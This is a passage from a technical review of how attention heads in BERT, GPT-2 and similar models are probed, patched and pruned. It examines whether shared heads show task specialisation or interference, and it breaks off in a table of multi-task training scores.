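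So the joint model still identifies nouns, and the information must reach its output layer in some other form, perhaps spread over several heads. For example, one head might output 1 for nouns and adjectives and 0 for verbs, while another outputs 1 for nouns and verbs and 0 for adjectives.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 1 | 1 |
| Adjective | 1 | 0 |
| Verb | 0 | 1 |

Neither head alone can identify a noun, but the two together identify every noun. With only one of them, a probe that breaks ties at random would score 50% on nouns. Many words need no head, because a word's own vector passes through every layer and the feed-forward parts can process it there.

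Clark and colleagues give evidence that information about syntax is spread out in this way. They trained a probe that combines all the heads. With $\alpha^k_{ij}$ for the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$, the probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$ is

$$p(i\mid j)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144}\big(w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\big)\right)$$

This version has only 288 weights. A second version lets the weights depend on the two words, so that for "the" and "car" the probe can give more weight to the head that is good at determiners. It finds 77% of links, compared with 34.5% for the best single head. Some of that gain comes from the word vectors and from training. But the same probe does far worse on attention from a BERT whose layers have random weights, so the trained attention patterns matter too.

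A head's output may also contain the information in a form that the nearest-average rule misses. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, and the first is always 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. The second varies widely because another task uses it, and averages 0.3 for nouns and −0.3 for verbs. A noun with the output (1, −5) then has a squared distance of 28.1 from the noun average and 26.1 from the verb average, so the probe classifies it as a verb. An output layer that uses only the first number would classify every word correctly. Joint training could easily produce this pattern, because five tasks share the head's 64 output numbers.

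A falling score from He and Choi's probe shows that single heads separate the labels less cleanly. It doesn't show that those heads have stopped helping the tagger, or that the tasks interfere. Training a linear probe on all the heads in a layer would test whether the layer still contains the label information, and removing the head that scores best on nouns from both models would test whether the tagger needs that head.

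### The best of 144 heads

For each label, He and Choi report the score of the best of the 144 heads, and picking the best of so many inflates the score. Suppose every head were right half the time on some label, with independent errors. The best head would score about 63% if the test had 100 words with that label, and about 51% if it had 10,000. Common nouns are very frequent, so selection can't explain their 91.4%, but it can explain much of the score for rare labels.

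Some rare labels do score 100% in He and Choi's full results. Consider a tag that occurs only once in the test data. If every head guessed independently among the 49 tags, the chance that at least one of them got this word right would be

$$1-\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^{144}\approx0.95$$

A perfect score on such a tag is what one should expect from heads that contain nothing.

Rare labels raise another problem if the averages are computed from the same words used for testing. He and Choi don't mention separate data for the averages in their description of the probe. If they used none, a label that occurs only once has an average equal to that word's own output, so the distance is zero and the probe labels the word correctly for every head.

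The bias shrinks only slowly as a label gets more common. Suppose a head's 64 outputs are independent random noise, and the probe has to choose between a rare label and a very common one. When the averages include the test words, the probe correctly identifies words with the rare label about 99.9% of the time if that label occurs twice, about 90% if it occurs ten times, and about 66% if it occurs a hundred times. Real outputs vary mostly in fewer than 64 directions, which would weaken the effect.

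Both problems have simple remedies. A researcher can compute the averages on training data, choose the best head on one half of the test data and score it on the other half. They should also report the number of words with each label beside the score. It helps to name the head too, because the best noun head may differ between the joint and single-task models, and comparing the maximum scores would then compare two different heads.

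### Control tasks

High accuracy can also mean that a probe has learned which words usually have which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with made-up labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and kept it for every occurrence of the word. "Car" might always be tagged as an adverb and "sold" as a number. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words.

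The control task for dependency links assigns each distinct word one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table shows the results for ELMo, an older encoder that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. The simple probe is a single matrix. The last row uses settings chosen to raise selectivity.

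| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Selectivity | Links: real | Links: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so nearly all of the layer's extra capacity goes into memorising. Limiting the layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on real tags and makes the probe much more selective. Even the simple probe, which has no hidden layer, gets 71.2% on random tags, so simplicity alone doesn't prevent memorising.

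Ranking parts of a network by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Tagging was slightly more accurate from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer just makes it easier to identify each word.

He and Choi's noun score could have the same explanation. If joint training made a head carry less information about the identity of words, the score would fall even if the head's information about grammar stayed the same. Running a control task in both models would help to show which kind of information changed. The probe has no trained weights, but it still uses 3,136 numbers estimated from labelled words (49 tag averages of 64 numbers each). A control that repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the best head, would also show how much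 of a score comes from that choice.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for removing ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed tag in the control, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, unlike in a natural language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe, and two models with different control scores may differ in how they represent words. Researchers still use control tasks. For instance, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random tags to the words of a part-of-speech dataset.

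The control tasks most relevant to attention heads come from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*. They worried that a head might link two words because the words often occur together, even when the grammar of the sentence doesn't connect them. One control makes a sentence ungrammatical by changing a word's form, such as replacing "introduced" with "introduction". The other pairs a word with a random, unrelated word and falsely labels them as, say, a verb and its subject. They then lower the rank of heads that also score well on these false examples.

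Ma and colleagues compared four ways of ranking the heads of BERT and RoBERTa for a relation. One uses the size of a head's attention, and another uses the size of the vectors the head moves. The other two hide one word and find the word whose attention or incoming vectors change the most. Without controls, the rank correlations between methods were always below 0.38 for BERT and 0.49 for RoBERTa. The controls raised these correlations by at least 0.1.

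They also made the rankings steadier across sentences of different lengths and structures. With both controls, rankings from different kinds of sentence correlated at 0.75 to 0.96, while without them the correlation fell as low as 0.22. So before controls, two researchers could name different "subject heads" in the same BERT just because they used different probes or different sentences. (The changed-word control may be too strict, since a head that still finds the subject of a garbled verb could be tolerant of errors rather than reliant on memorised pairs.)

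### Testing whether a head does the same job in two tasks

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that a model uses what the probe finds when it does a task. Showing that requires an intervention, and the most detailed example is still from Merullo and colleagues. They compared how GPT-2 Medium does the names task with how it names the colour of one of three listed objects.

Path patching measures how one head affects another. For example, the first text might be "Maria and John went home. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Maria". A second text might instead end with "Maria gave a book to", which makes the answer "John".

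1. Run the model on both texts and store every head's output.
2. Run the second text again, but give one head, the sender, its output from the first text. Keep all other heads at their stored values except a chosen receiver, which recomputes its output.
3. Run the second text once more with only the receiver's new output in place, and measure how far the model's preference between the two names shifts.

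The shift measures the sender's effect through that receiver alone. Merullo and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the answer, then for heads that affect those, and so on back through the network.

In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover" heads copy a word into the answer, but the middle step differs. In the names task, three "inhibition" heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. In the colours task, three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about. Blocking these three heads' attention from the final position to the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the rate for guessing among three colours. The same block on three random heads from those layers had no effect.

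The team also counted one head that lowers the score of the word it attends to and matters only in the names task. This brings the two lists to 29 and 28 heads. They share 25, while two random lists of this size from the model's 384 heads would share about two. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit has almost no heads in common with the circuit for deciding which of two numbers is greater, so a high overlap between tasks isn't automatic.

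The strongest evidence that the heads have the same function in both tasks comes from an attempt to fix the model's performance on the colours task. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the score-lowering head to attend to the two wrong colours. If the movers respond to inhibition the same way in both tasks, they should then attend less to those colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
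|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Score-lowering head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 points on average, their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, and the model made no new mistakes.

The researchers had to specify the wrong colours for the heads, so 93.7% doesn't measure what the model can do by itself. The gain from the score-lowering head is weak evidence of reuse, because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is stronger evidence, because it depends on how the mover heads respond. It shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works in both tasks, although the model makes good use of it in only one. The mover heads therefore do the same job in both tasks, while the inhibition heads could but normally don't.

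Later work has found reuse in some other settings. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found in 2024 that the model reused the names circuit on reworded prompts, with some extra connections. In 2026, de Varda and colleagues studied whether circuit overlap predicts accuracy on arithmetic problems written in digits or in words.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* selects a set of heads on symbolic prompts, tests it on prompts in ordinary language, and compares it with a set of the same size selected on the ordinary-language prompts. The symbolic set also had an effect on the ordinary-language prompts, which supports partial reuse. But both kinds of prompt ask for a yes or a no, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or only prepare the answer. Similarly, both of Merullo and colleagues' tasks end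 by copying a word from the prompt, and the heads used for the two tasks overlap most at that step.

### Comparing heads by their weights

Another approach compares the heads' weight matrices without running the model on any text. In BERT-base and GPT-2 small, the vector at each token has 768 dimensions, but each of a head's four matrices reads from or writes to only a 64-dimensional subspace. If an early head writes into the subspace from which a later head forms its queries, the early head can influence which tokens the later one attends to.

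Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far two such subspaces overlap. The principal angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ between two $m$-dimensional subspaces come from finding the closest pair of directions, one in each, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. The projection kernel adds up their squared cosines:

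$$\mathrm{PK}(\mathcal S,\mathcal S')=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i=\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of each matrix, $U$ and $U'$, are perpendicular unit vectors that span its subspace, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. For example, a floor and a wall share one direction, the line where they meet, and are otherwise at right angles, so their kernel is 1 + 0 = 1. For GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0 to 64 and averages $64^2/768\approx5.3$ for two random subspaces.

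The composition score, an earlier measure from Elhage and colleagues, multiplies the heads' matrices together, so a few directions with large weights can dominate it. The composition score and the projection kernel rank most pairs of heads similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlation is between −0.25 and 0.19. The projection kernel's top pairs include more heads with known roles in the names task, such as an inhibition head that writes where later mover heads read.

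The kernel describes which heads can communicate regardless of the text, so it can't show that two tasks use a connection differently. It could help compare He and Choi's single-task models, which all began as the same BERT. A researcher could measure how much the subspaces of head 3 in layer 6 overlap between a model trained on POS and one trained on SRL, then do the same for two models trained on POS. Lower overlap between the tasks than between the two POS models would suggest that the tasks had changed the head in different ways.

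High subspace overlap wouldn't prove that a head attends to the same words for both tasks. Multiplying the head's query matrix by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix leaves its subspace unchanged and the kernel at 64, but the head will attend to different words unless the key matrix changes to match.

A joint encoder receives a text with no indication of the task, so on a given sentence every head produces the same output for all five tasks. The tasks can differ only in how their output layers use it. Patching could test whether two tasks use the same information from a head. For example, a researcher could take "Maria sold the car" and replace a head's output at "car" with its output at "car" in "Maria slept in the car", where the car is not the direct object. If the parser then stops marking "car" as the direct object and the role labeller stops marking it as the thing sold, both tasks use the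 same information from that head. If only the parser's label changes, the role labeller must get this information elsewhere, even if pruning keeps the head for both tasks.

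## When a pruned model misrepresents the full one

Probes examine a trained model without changing it, but many pruning methods train the model's weights as they remove heads. Researchers still tend to infer that if a head survived pruning for a task, the full model must have used that head for part of the task.

Inferring a head's role in the full model from the pruned one assumes that the surviving head already had that role before pruning and that the dropped heads did not. Retraining can make both assumptions false. Suppose that in a full model trained to parse, head P links each verb to its object, while head Q mostly attends to the previous word. If the gate on P closes early, further training can teach Q to find objects, much as functions moved between heads in Voita and colleagues' translation models. Parsing stays accurate, and the mask keeps Q and drops P, although P was the head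 that found objects in the full model.

### Retraining the wrong heads

Deliberately keeping the wrong parts of a model can show how much retraining hides. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) did this in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the nine GLUE tasks, with five random seeds for each task's output layer. They computed gradient scores for all heads and feed-forward blocks, removed the lowest-scoring tenth of the heads and one block, and repeated this while the model kept at least 90% of its original performance.

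They call the remaining parts the "good" subnetwork, which usually contained more than half of the model. For comparison, they drew a random subnetwork of the same size. They also built a "bad" one from everything that pruning had dropped, topped up to the same size with a random sample of the survivors. They tested each subnetwork straight after pruning, then reset its weights to those of pre-trained BERT, fine-tuned it again and retested it. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after this retraining. (CoLA and STS-B, which rates how similar two sentences are, use correlations, so guessing gives about 0.)

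| Task | Full model | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 76 → 80 | 64 → 79 | 60 → 80 |
| SST-2 | 93 | 84 → 87 | 69 → 89 | 62 → 86 |
| QNLI | 92 | 83 → 89 | 69 → 84 | 63 → 77 |
| CoLA | 56 | 51 → 50 | 43 → 42 | 34 → 41 |
| STS-B | 89 | 80 → 75 | 53 → 79 | 32 → 61 |

Before retraining, performance on every task depends on which parts of the model are kept. After retraining, the bad subnetwork for MNLI does as well as the good one, so the retrained scores alone are not enough to tell which mask was better.

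The bad subnetworks, however, include some of the good parts. If the good subnetwork has 60% of the parts, the bad one has the other 40% plus a third of the good ones. An experiment with smaller subnetworks avoids this overlap. Prasanna and colleagues kept only the "super-survivors", the parts that survived with all five seeds, which made up about 10% to 30% of the model. They compared these with equally small sets of the parts least likely to survive and with random sets from the remainder. Straight after pruning, nearly all of these small subnetworks scored close to guessing. The table gives their scores after retraining.

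| Task | Super-survivors | Random | Least likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 76 | 75 | 77 |
| SST-2 | 84 | 85 | 83 |
| QQP | 87 | 83 | 87 |
| QNLI | 83 | 76 | 57 |
| CoLA | 49 | 15 | 13 |
| STS-B | 80 | 12 | 13 |

Prasanna and colleagues conclude that the other two sets did nearly as well on six of the nine tasks. Three of those six, RTE, MRPC and WNLI (a small test of what pronouns refer to), are not very informative, because even the super-survivors scored at or near what a model gets by always giving the most common answer. On the remaining six tasks, shown in the table, the other two sets did nearly as well on three and worse on three. Parts that pruning almost never kept can learn MNLI as well as parts that it always kept, but they fail to learn CoLA or STS-B, which have at most about 10,000 training examples. How much retraining hides a poor mask can therefore range from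 completely to hardly at all, depending on the task.

The dropped parts evidently still held something useful from pre-training, since retrained bad subnetworks of the larger size averaged 67 over the nine tasks, while randomly initialised ones of the same size averaged 52. But when the team pruned single weights instead of heads and blocks, the retrained bad subnetwork for MNLI reached only 62, against 84 for the good one. Pruning by weight therefore seems to keep something that retraining can't easily replace.

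The surviving heads also varied between seeds. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between several runs, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For head survival, it was between 0.15 and 0.32 on every task. If each run keeps half the heads, two runs on the *same* task share 58% to 66% of their surviving heads, compared with 50% for random masks. At any pruning step, most heads had low scores, and removing any of them would have worked about equally well.

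The overlap between tasks is hard to interpret. MRPC and QNLI shared over half of their surviving heads, but chance alone would produce about that much overlap if each task kept half of the model's heads. The overlap also did not follow task type, since MRPC shared more heads with MNLI than with QQP, although MRPC and QQP both concern paraphrases.

He and Choi's maps were much steadier, with correlations between runs of about 0.8 or more by the earlier rough calculation. So masks for BERT aren't always unstable. Training gates for 30 epochs may break ties between heads more consistently than ranking the heads once, and strong preferences for certain layers would also raise the correlation.

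### Pruning heads at random

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random rather than by importance score before fine-tuning. BERT-base lost less than one point on average across MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2 with half its heads removed. A translation model lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60% of its 144 heads removed. It lost 1.62 BLEU from English to Russian and 1.03 from English to German when only one head was left in each set of eight.

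The scores with random heads provide a baseline for trained masks. On MNLI, BERT scored 83.0% with 72 random heads, and the best 72-head mask in Li, Cotterell and Sachan's comparison scored 83.9%. With 14 random heads, BERT scored 75.1%, while a trained mask of 12 heads scored 79.7%. The two studies used different training settings, so the gaps are approximate, but choosing heads carefully seems to help little until most have been removed. A retrained model's good performance with half its heads is therefore poor evidence that pruning kept the right ones.

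Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had found important, which are the lower layers for self-attention and the upper layers for encoder-decoder attention. At each of five pruning levels, one version kept most of its heads in those layers and another did the reverse. With half the heads pruned, the first scored 29.01 BLEU and the second 29.35. The other levels also showed no consistent advantage for either version.

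The experiment is weaker evidence against importance scores than the paper's title suggests. It varied how many heads each layer kept but chose the individual heads at random, so it did not test whether a particular head, such as the one that attends to rare words, is worth keeping.

In 14 of 16 comparisons on BERT, removing every head from the middle layers did more damage than removing every head from the same number of layers at the two ends. QNLI accuracy was 86.1% without the heads in the four middle layers, compared with 90.5% without those in the top two and bottom two. He and Choi's five tasks all had most of their heads in those middle layers, 5 to 8. Even after retraining, the rest of the network does not fully replace the middle layers' heads, but the gap was only 0.6 points on MNLI and 0.2 on QQP.

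No particular heads seemed to take over from the missing ones. During fine-tuning on MNLI, the average change in attention weights differed by less than 10% between any two layers. (A small change in the right direction can still give a head a new function, so this doesn't show that every head took on an equal share of the work.)

A model trained with a pruned layout from the start can sometimes do as well as one pruned during training. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) removed a quarter of a language model's heads two thirds of the way through pre-training, and the model finished with a perplexity of 23.05. A model that had the same reduced layout from the beginning finished slightly better, at 22.68. All the heads in a layer start out random, so what the second model took from the pruned one was mainly the number of heads in each layer. Here too, a particular head's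 survival is weak evidence of what it had learned, although this was a single run and Voita and colleagues had found the opposite for translation models.

### What heads do now and what they could do

A good reply to both 2020 studies is that retraining shows what heads *could* do, while importance concerns what they do now. A model may depend on a head even if another head could be trained to replace it.

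Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. One can measure a head's importance with all other heads fixed, or let them adapt to its absence. With $\theta$ for the trained weights and $\theta'$ for any weights the model could have instead, the two measures are

$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}}=\mathcal{L}(\theta;\text{without }h)-\mathcal{L}(\theta),\qquad \Delta_{\text{free}}=\min_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(\theta';\text{without }h)-\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

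After a head is removed, the lowest loss that retraining can reach can't be higher than the loss before retraining, because leaving the remaining weights unchanged is one of the options. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.9 at first and by 0.05 after retraining, the model relies on the head now but could learn to work without it.

Experiments that keep the weights fixed show that a model's current use of its heads is far from arbitrary. In Prasanna and colleagues' tests, good subnetworks beat random ones by 12 points on MNLI before retraining. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro replaced their trained masks with random ones of the same size, GPT-2-XL's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 61% to 20%. But the difference may be small when few heads are removed. In *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), random pruning of GPT-2 sometimes gave lower perplexity than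 pruning by score until about 12% of heads were removed, and was consistently worse beyond that.

Wen and colleagues suggest that two results seem to conflict because only one study let the remaining heads adapt. They report that Kovaleva and colleagues, who disabled heads without retraining, found that the most important heads usually had no interpretable pattern. Voita and colleagues, who did let the other heads adapt, found that most of the surviving heads had a recognisable role. The explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the results of Prasanna and colleagues, who ranked heads with the weights fixed. They found almost no correlation (0.015) between a head being a super-survivor and its attention pattern being complex enough to reflect grammar.

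Wen and colleagues point out that neither measure suits every purpose. The fixed measure tests the model with a head suddenly missing, a situation it wasn't trained for. Under the free measure, if the remaining heads change a great deal, they no longer correspond to the heads of the original model. The fixed measure is the relevant one for finding which heads two tasks share in a given model, even though self-repair and replacement values distort it. The free measure shows whether other parts of the model could take over a task.

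### Reading a transformer from its parts

Wen and colleagues' main results concern a different problem, which is that even a head that clearly matters may not reveal how the model does its task. They studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. To close the next bracket in "[()", a model has to know that "[" is still open. A programmer would keep a stack of open brackets, and one might expect a trained head to attend to the bracket at the top of that stack.

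The theory covers transformers with two layers, in which the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth (how many brackets are open at that point). In the second layer, let $w_y$ be the weight that the last bracket gives to bracket $y$ before normalisation, and $v_y$ the value vector of $y$. An opening bracket $a$ and its partner $a'$ together contribute

$$c=w_a v_a+w_{a'}v_{a'}$$

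Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a model that predicts optimally on texts of every length must have $c=0$ for every matching pair. (The vectors here are those left after the normalisation step has subtracted their mean.)

The core of the proof is to insert the same matching pair into a text $\beta$ times. This doesn't change which bracket is still open, so the right answer stays the same. If the rest of the text contributes $r$, the total is now $r+\beta c$, which the model rescales to unit length:

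$$\frac{r+\beta c}{\lVert r+\beta c\rVert}\;\to\;\frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert}\quad\text{as }\beta\to\infty$$

Unless $c$ is zero, the insertions eventually outweigh $r$, which holds the information about the open bracket. The layer also adds back the last bracket's own vector, but that doesn't contain the information either. The model must then fail on some long text. The argument resembles the pumping lemma, a standard way to prove limits on simple machines by repeating part of their input. For models that are only nearly optimal on texts of length $N$, a second theorem limits a pair's contribution to an amount proportional to $1/N$.

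This cancellation is also sufficient if the vectors are chosen suitably and the feed-forward part is large enough. Many attention patterns allow it, including a uniform one, which gives every bracket the same weight. The only requirement is that each closing bracket's value vector is the negative of its partner's. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" then cancel, leaving the vector for "[", from which the feed-forward part can predict that "]" comes next. None of this is visible in the attention pattern. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate.

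Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the stack pattern either. Across 40 random starts, two-layer models with one head per layer were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns on a test text differed by 2.20 on average, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. With the restricted first layer, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depends a good deal on the architecture.

These are tiny models of an artificial language. Someone who examines the attention weights, value vectors and feed-forward part together can also fully understand the cancelling method. Wen and colleagues accept that this kind of analysis can work, but they object to inferring a function from one part alone, such as naming a surviving head after its attention pattern.

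Another of their theorems applies to pruning itself. If a random transformer is sufficiently wide and four times as deep as any target transformer with suitably bounded weights, then with high probability deleting some of the random network's weights turns it into a close approximation of the target. The proof uses half of the random layers to imitate the target and turns the rest into layers that pass their input on unchanged. Because these unchanging layers can go anywhere, any given weight matrix could look the same in two pruned networks that do completely different things.

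Choosing what to delete can therefore be a form of training. Even with frozen weights, a pruned model might perform a task using a solution that the full model never used. This risk is much smaller for heads than the theorem might suggest, because the proof deletes single weights, while a head mask for BERT-base has only 144 yes-or-no choices.

### Different masks for the same computation

Nam and colleagues' repeated runs suggested that several masks may be equally good, even with frozen weights. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that can do a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that even small networks contain several circuits that meet the usual criteria for explaining the same behaviour. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

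Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* how this can create a false impression of specialisation. They used a copying task in which the model should produce D after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from common to rare, plus a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia language models, 75 in all. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences could be mistaken for evidence that the models process rare tokens with different parts.

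Yet the connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction for the same band also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". Their tests did find separate parts in small transformers that they had trained to follow two different rules. The methods can therefore detect real differences, though they could still miss very small ones.

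Real differences between circuits can also occur within a single named task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from one variant of a task can perform poorly on another. A transfer test can show whether such differences are real. For He and Choi's tasks, this would mean running part-of-speech tagging with the mask for semantic role labelling, and the reverse, on one joint model with frozen weights. If both tasks did equally well with either mask, the differences between the masks would not be evidence of specialisation.

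### Is the head the right unit?

Most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have at least two functions, so two tasks can keep the same head and use different parts of its output. None of these comparisons show this, because they only record whether a task uses a head. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can also prune parts of a head. It keeps the model's weights frozen and trains Hard Concrete gates on whole attention and feed-forward blocks, on heads, and on single numbers within both kinds of block. Closing the gate on a block or head also closes all the gates inside it.

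A closed gate replaces a part's normal output with its output on a slightly altered text, so that with gate value $m$ the part passes on

$$m\,h^{\text{clean}}+(1-m)\,h^{\text{corrupted}}$$

In one task, GPT-2 must complete "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19" with a later year. The altered text has 1901 instead of 1950, so only the parts that carry information about the year need to be kept. The other two tasks are the names task and choosing "he" or "she" to match a first name. The table comes from the layer-by-layer results for GPT-2 small.

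| Task | Accuracy | Heads kept (of 144) | Output numbers kept within those heads | Feed-forward blocks kept (of 12) | Hidden feed-forward units kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 95.8% | 34 | 65% | 6 | 26% |
| Pronouns | 98.4% | 32 | 61% | 3 | 9% |
| Later year | 99.2% | 9 | 76% | 6 | 9% |

Each task needed only about two thirds to three quarters of the output of the heads it kept. If two tasks kept the same head but used different halves of its 64 output numbers, a head mask would count the head as shared. Comparing the finer masks within the head would show that the tasks use different parts of it.

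The individual numbers in a head's output are not natural units. Mixing a head's 64 outputs with any invertible matrix, then undoing the mixing in the output matrix, leaves what the head does unchanged. But it can spread a function that occupied ten numbers over all 64. Hidden feed-forward units are a safer choice because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which prevents this kind of mixing.

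Finer masks also give pruning more ways to create a new solution. Haider and colleagues train 55,465 gates on GPT-2 small with 200 examples or fewer. They warn that pruning with zeros or averages may learn a new solution instead of finding the existing one, which is partly why they use altered texts. The risk remains because the gates are still trained towards the right answer. Five random seeds gave highly consistent masks, which is reassuring, but this check covered only the names task in one Llama model. On names and pronouns, the pruned model's full range of predictions also differed more from the original's than with a rival method that kept every feed-forward block.

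The largest omission in head pruning is the feed-forward blocks, which it leaves switched on. In the names task, four layers kept their feed-forward block but no heads. A head mask would record those layers as unused. Two tasks could also have identical head masks but depend on different feed-forward units, so showing that tasks rely on the same heads does not show that they rely on the same parts of the network.

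The number of heads a task seems to need also depends on whether the feed-forward blocks are pruned. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, 22% of heads survived when they pruned only heads, but 49% survived when they pruned feed-forward blocks too. They infer that a model with fewer blocks has to rely more on its heads.

For other purposes, a head is too small a unit. A function may be spread over several heads, and different training runs may divide it differently. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, to which all the heads add their outputs, varied much less than individual heads did across models trained from different starting weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerge at about the same point in training in different runs of a Pythia model, but not in the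 same place. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4.

A head mask also doesn't show which connections matter, since each surviving head keeps all of its links to later components. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing links of the selected components, instead of only the selected links, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Much of a mask's good performance could therefore come from unselected links.

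### Checks on a mask

The mistakes described here are fairly easy to detect. A single random mask isn't enough for comparison, because it can do well by chance. For a second ranking, Choi and colleagues compared the gradient score with simpler criteria, such as the size of a head's weights and how narrowly it focuses its attention.

Removing heads and restoring them can together distinguish duplicate heads from heads that work together. To test restoration, a researcher runs the model on an altered text and gives selected heads the output they produce on the original text. If two heads are duplicates, removing one doesn't hurt performance, but restoring one brings back the right answer. If the task needs both heads, removing either one hurts performance, and restoring only one helps little.

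| Check | What to do | False conclusion it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | Keep equally many random heads in each layer, treat the model the same way, and repeat with several draws | "The task needs these particular heads", when almost any set of that size would do |
| Several seeds | Prune several times for each task, and compare runs on one task before comparing tasks | "These two tasks use different heads", when two runs on the same task differ as much |
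| Frozen weights | Apply the mask to the original model without retraining | "The full model did the task with these heads", when they learned to do it during pruning |
| Second scoring method | Rank the heads again by a different criterion, ideally measured removals | "These heads matter most", when the list mainly reflects the choice of score |
| Restoring heads | Give dropped heads back their normal output, alone and in place of survivors | "The dropped heads play no part in the task", when they duplicate the survivors |

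## Testing whether shared heads make tasks interfere

A mask that passes all these checks shows that tasks use the same heads, but not that sharing them does any harm. He and Choi claim that it does. In their Stem Cell Hypothesis, tasks compete to fine-tune the same heads, and this competition causes negative transfer, where a task performs worse because the model also trains on other tasks.

Training on one task can harm another through the weights they share. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to those weights. A small step on task B with learning rate $\eta$ changes task A's loss by about

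$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_A\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$$

Training on B also helps A if the product is positive, but the gradients conflict if it is negative. Suppose a head had only two weights, with $g_A=(1,2)$ and $g_B=(1,-3)$. The product is −5, so a step on B alone raises A's loss by 5$\eta$. A step using the sum of the gradients, (2, −1), lowers B's loss by 5$\eta$ and leaves A's unchanged.

The hypothesis therefore holds only if tasks conflict in the heads they share and those conflicts lower the final scores. He and Choi inferred competition from the similar utilisation maps, the lower accuracy of joint models and the drop in probe scores, without directly measuring the conflicts or their effect on the final scores.

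### What joint training costs

The table shows how much each task's score differs between a single-task model and the joint model for all five tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Task | BERT alone | BERT joint | Change, BERT | Change, RoBERTa | Change, ELECTRA | Change, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 98.32 | 98.25 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| NER | 89.04 | 88.94 | −0.10 | +0.73 | +0.16 | +0.26 |
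| DEP | 94.24 | 93.84 | −0.40 | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| CON | 94.43 | 94.10 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| SRL | 82.93 | 82.30 | −0.63 | +0.04 | +0.28 | −0.25 |

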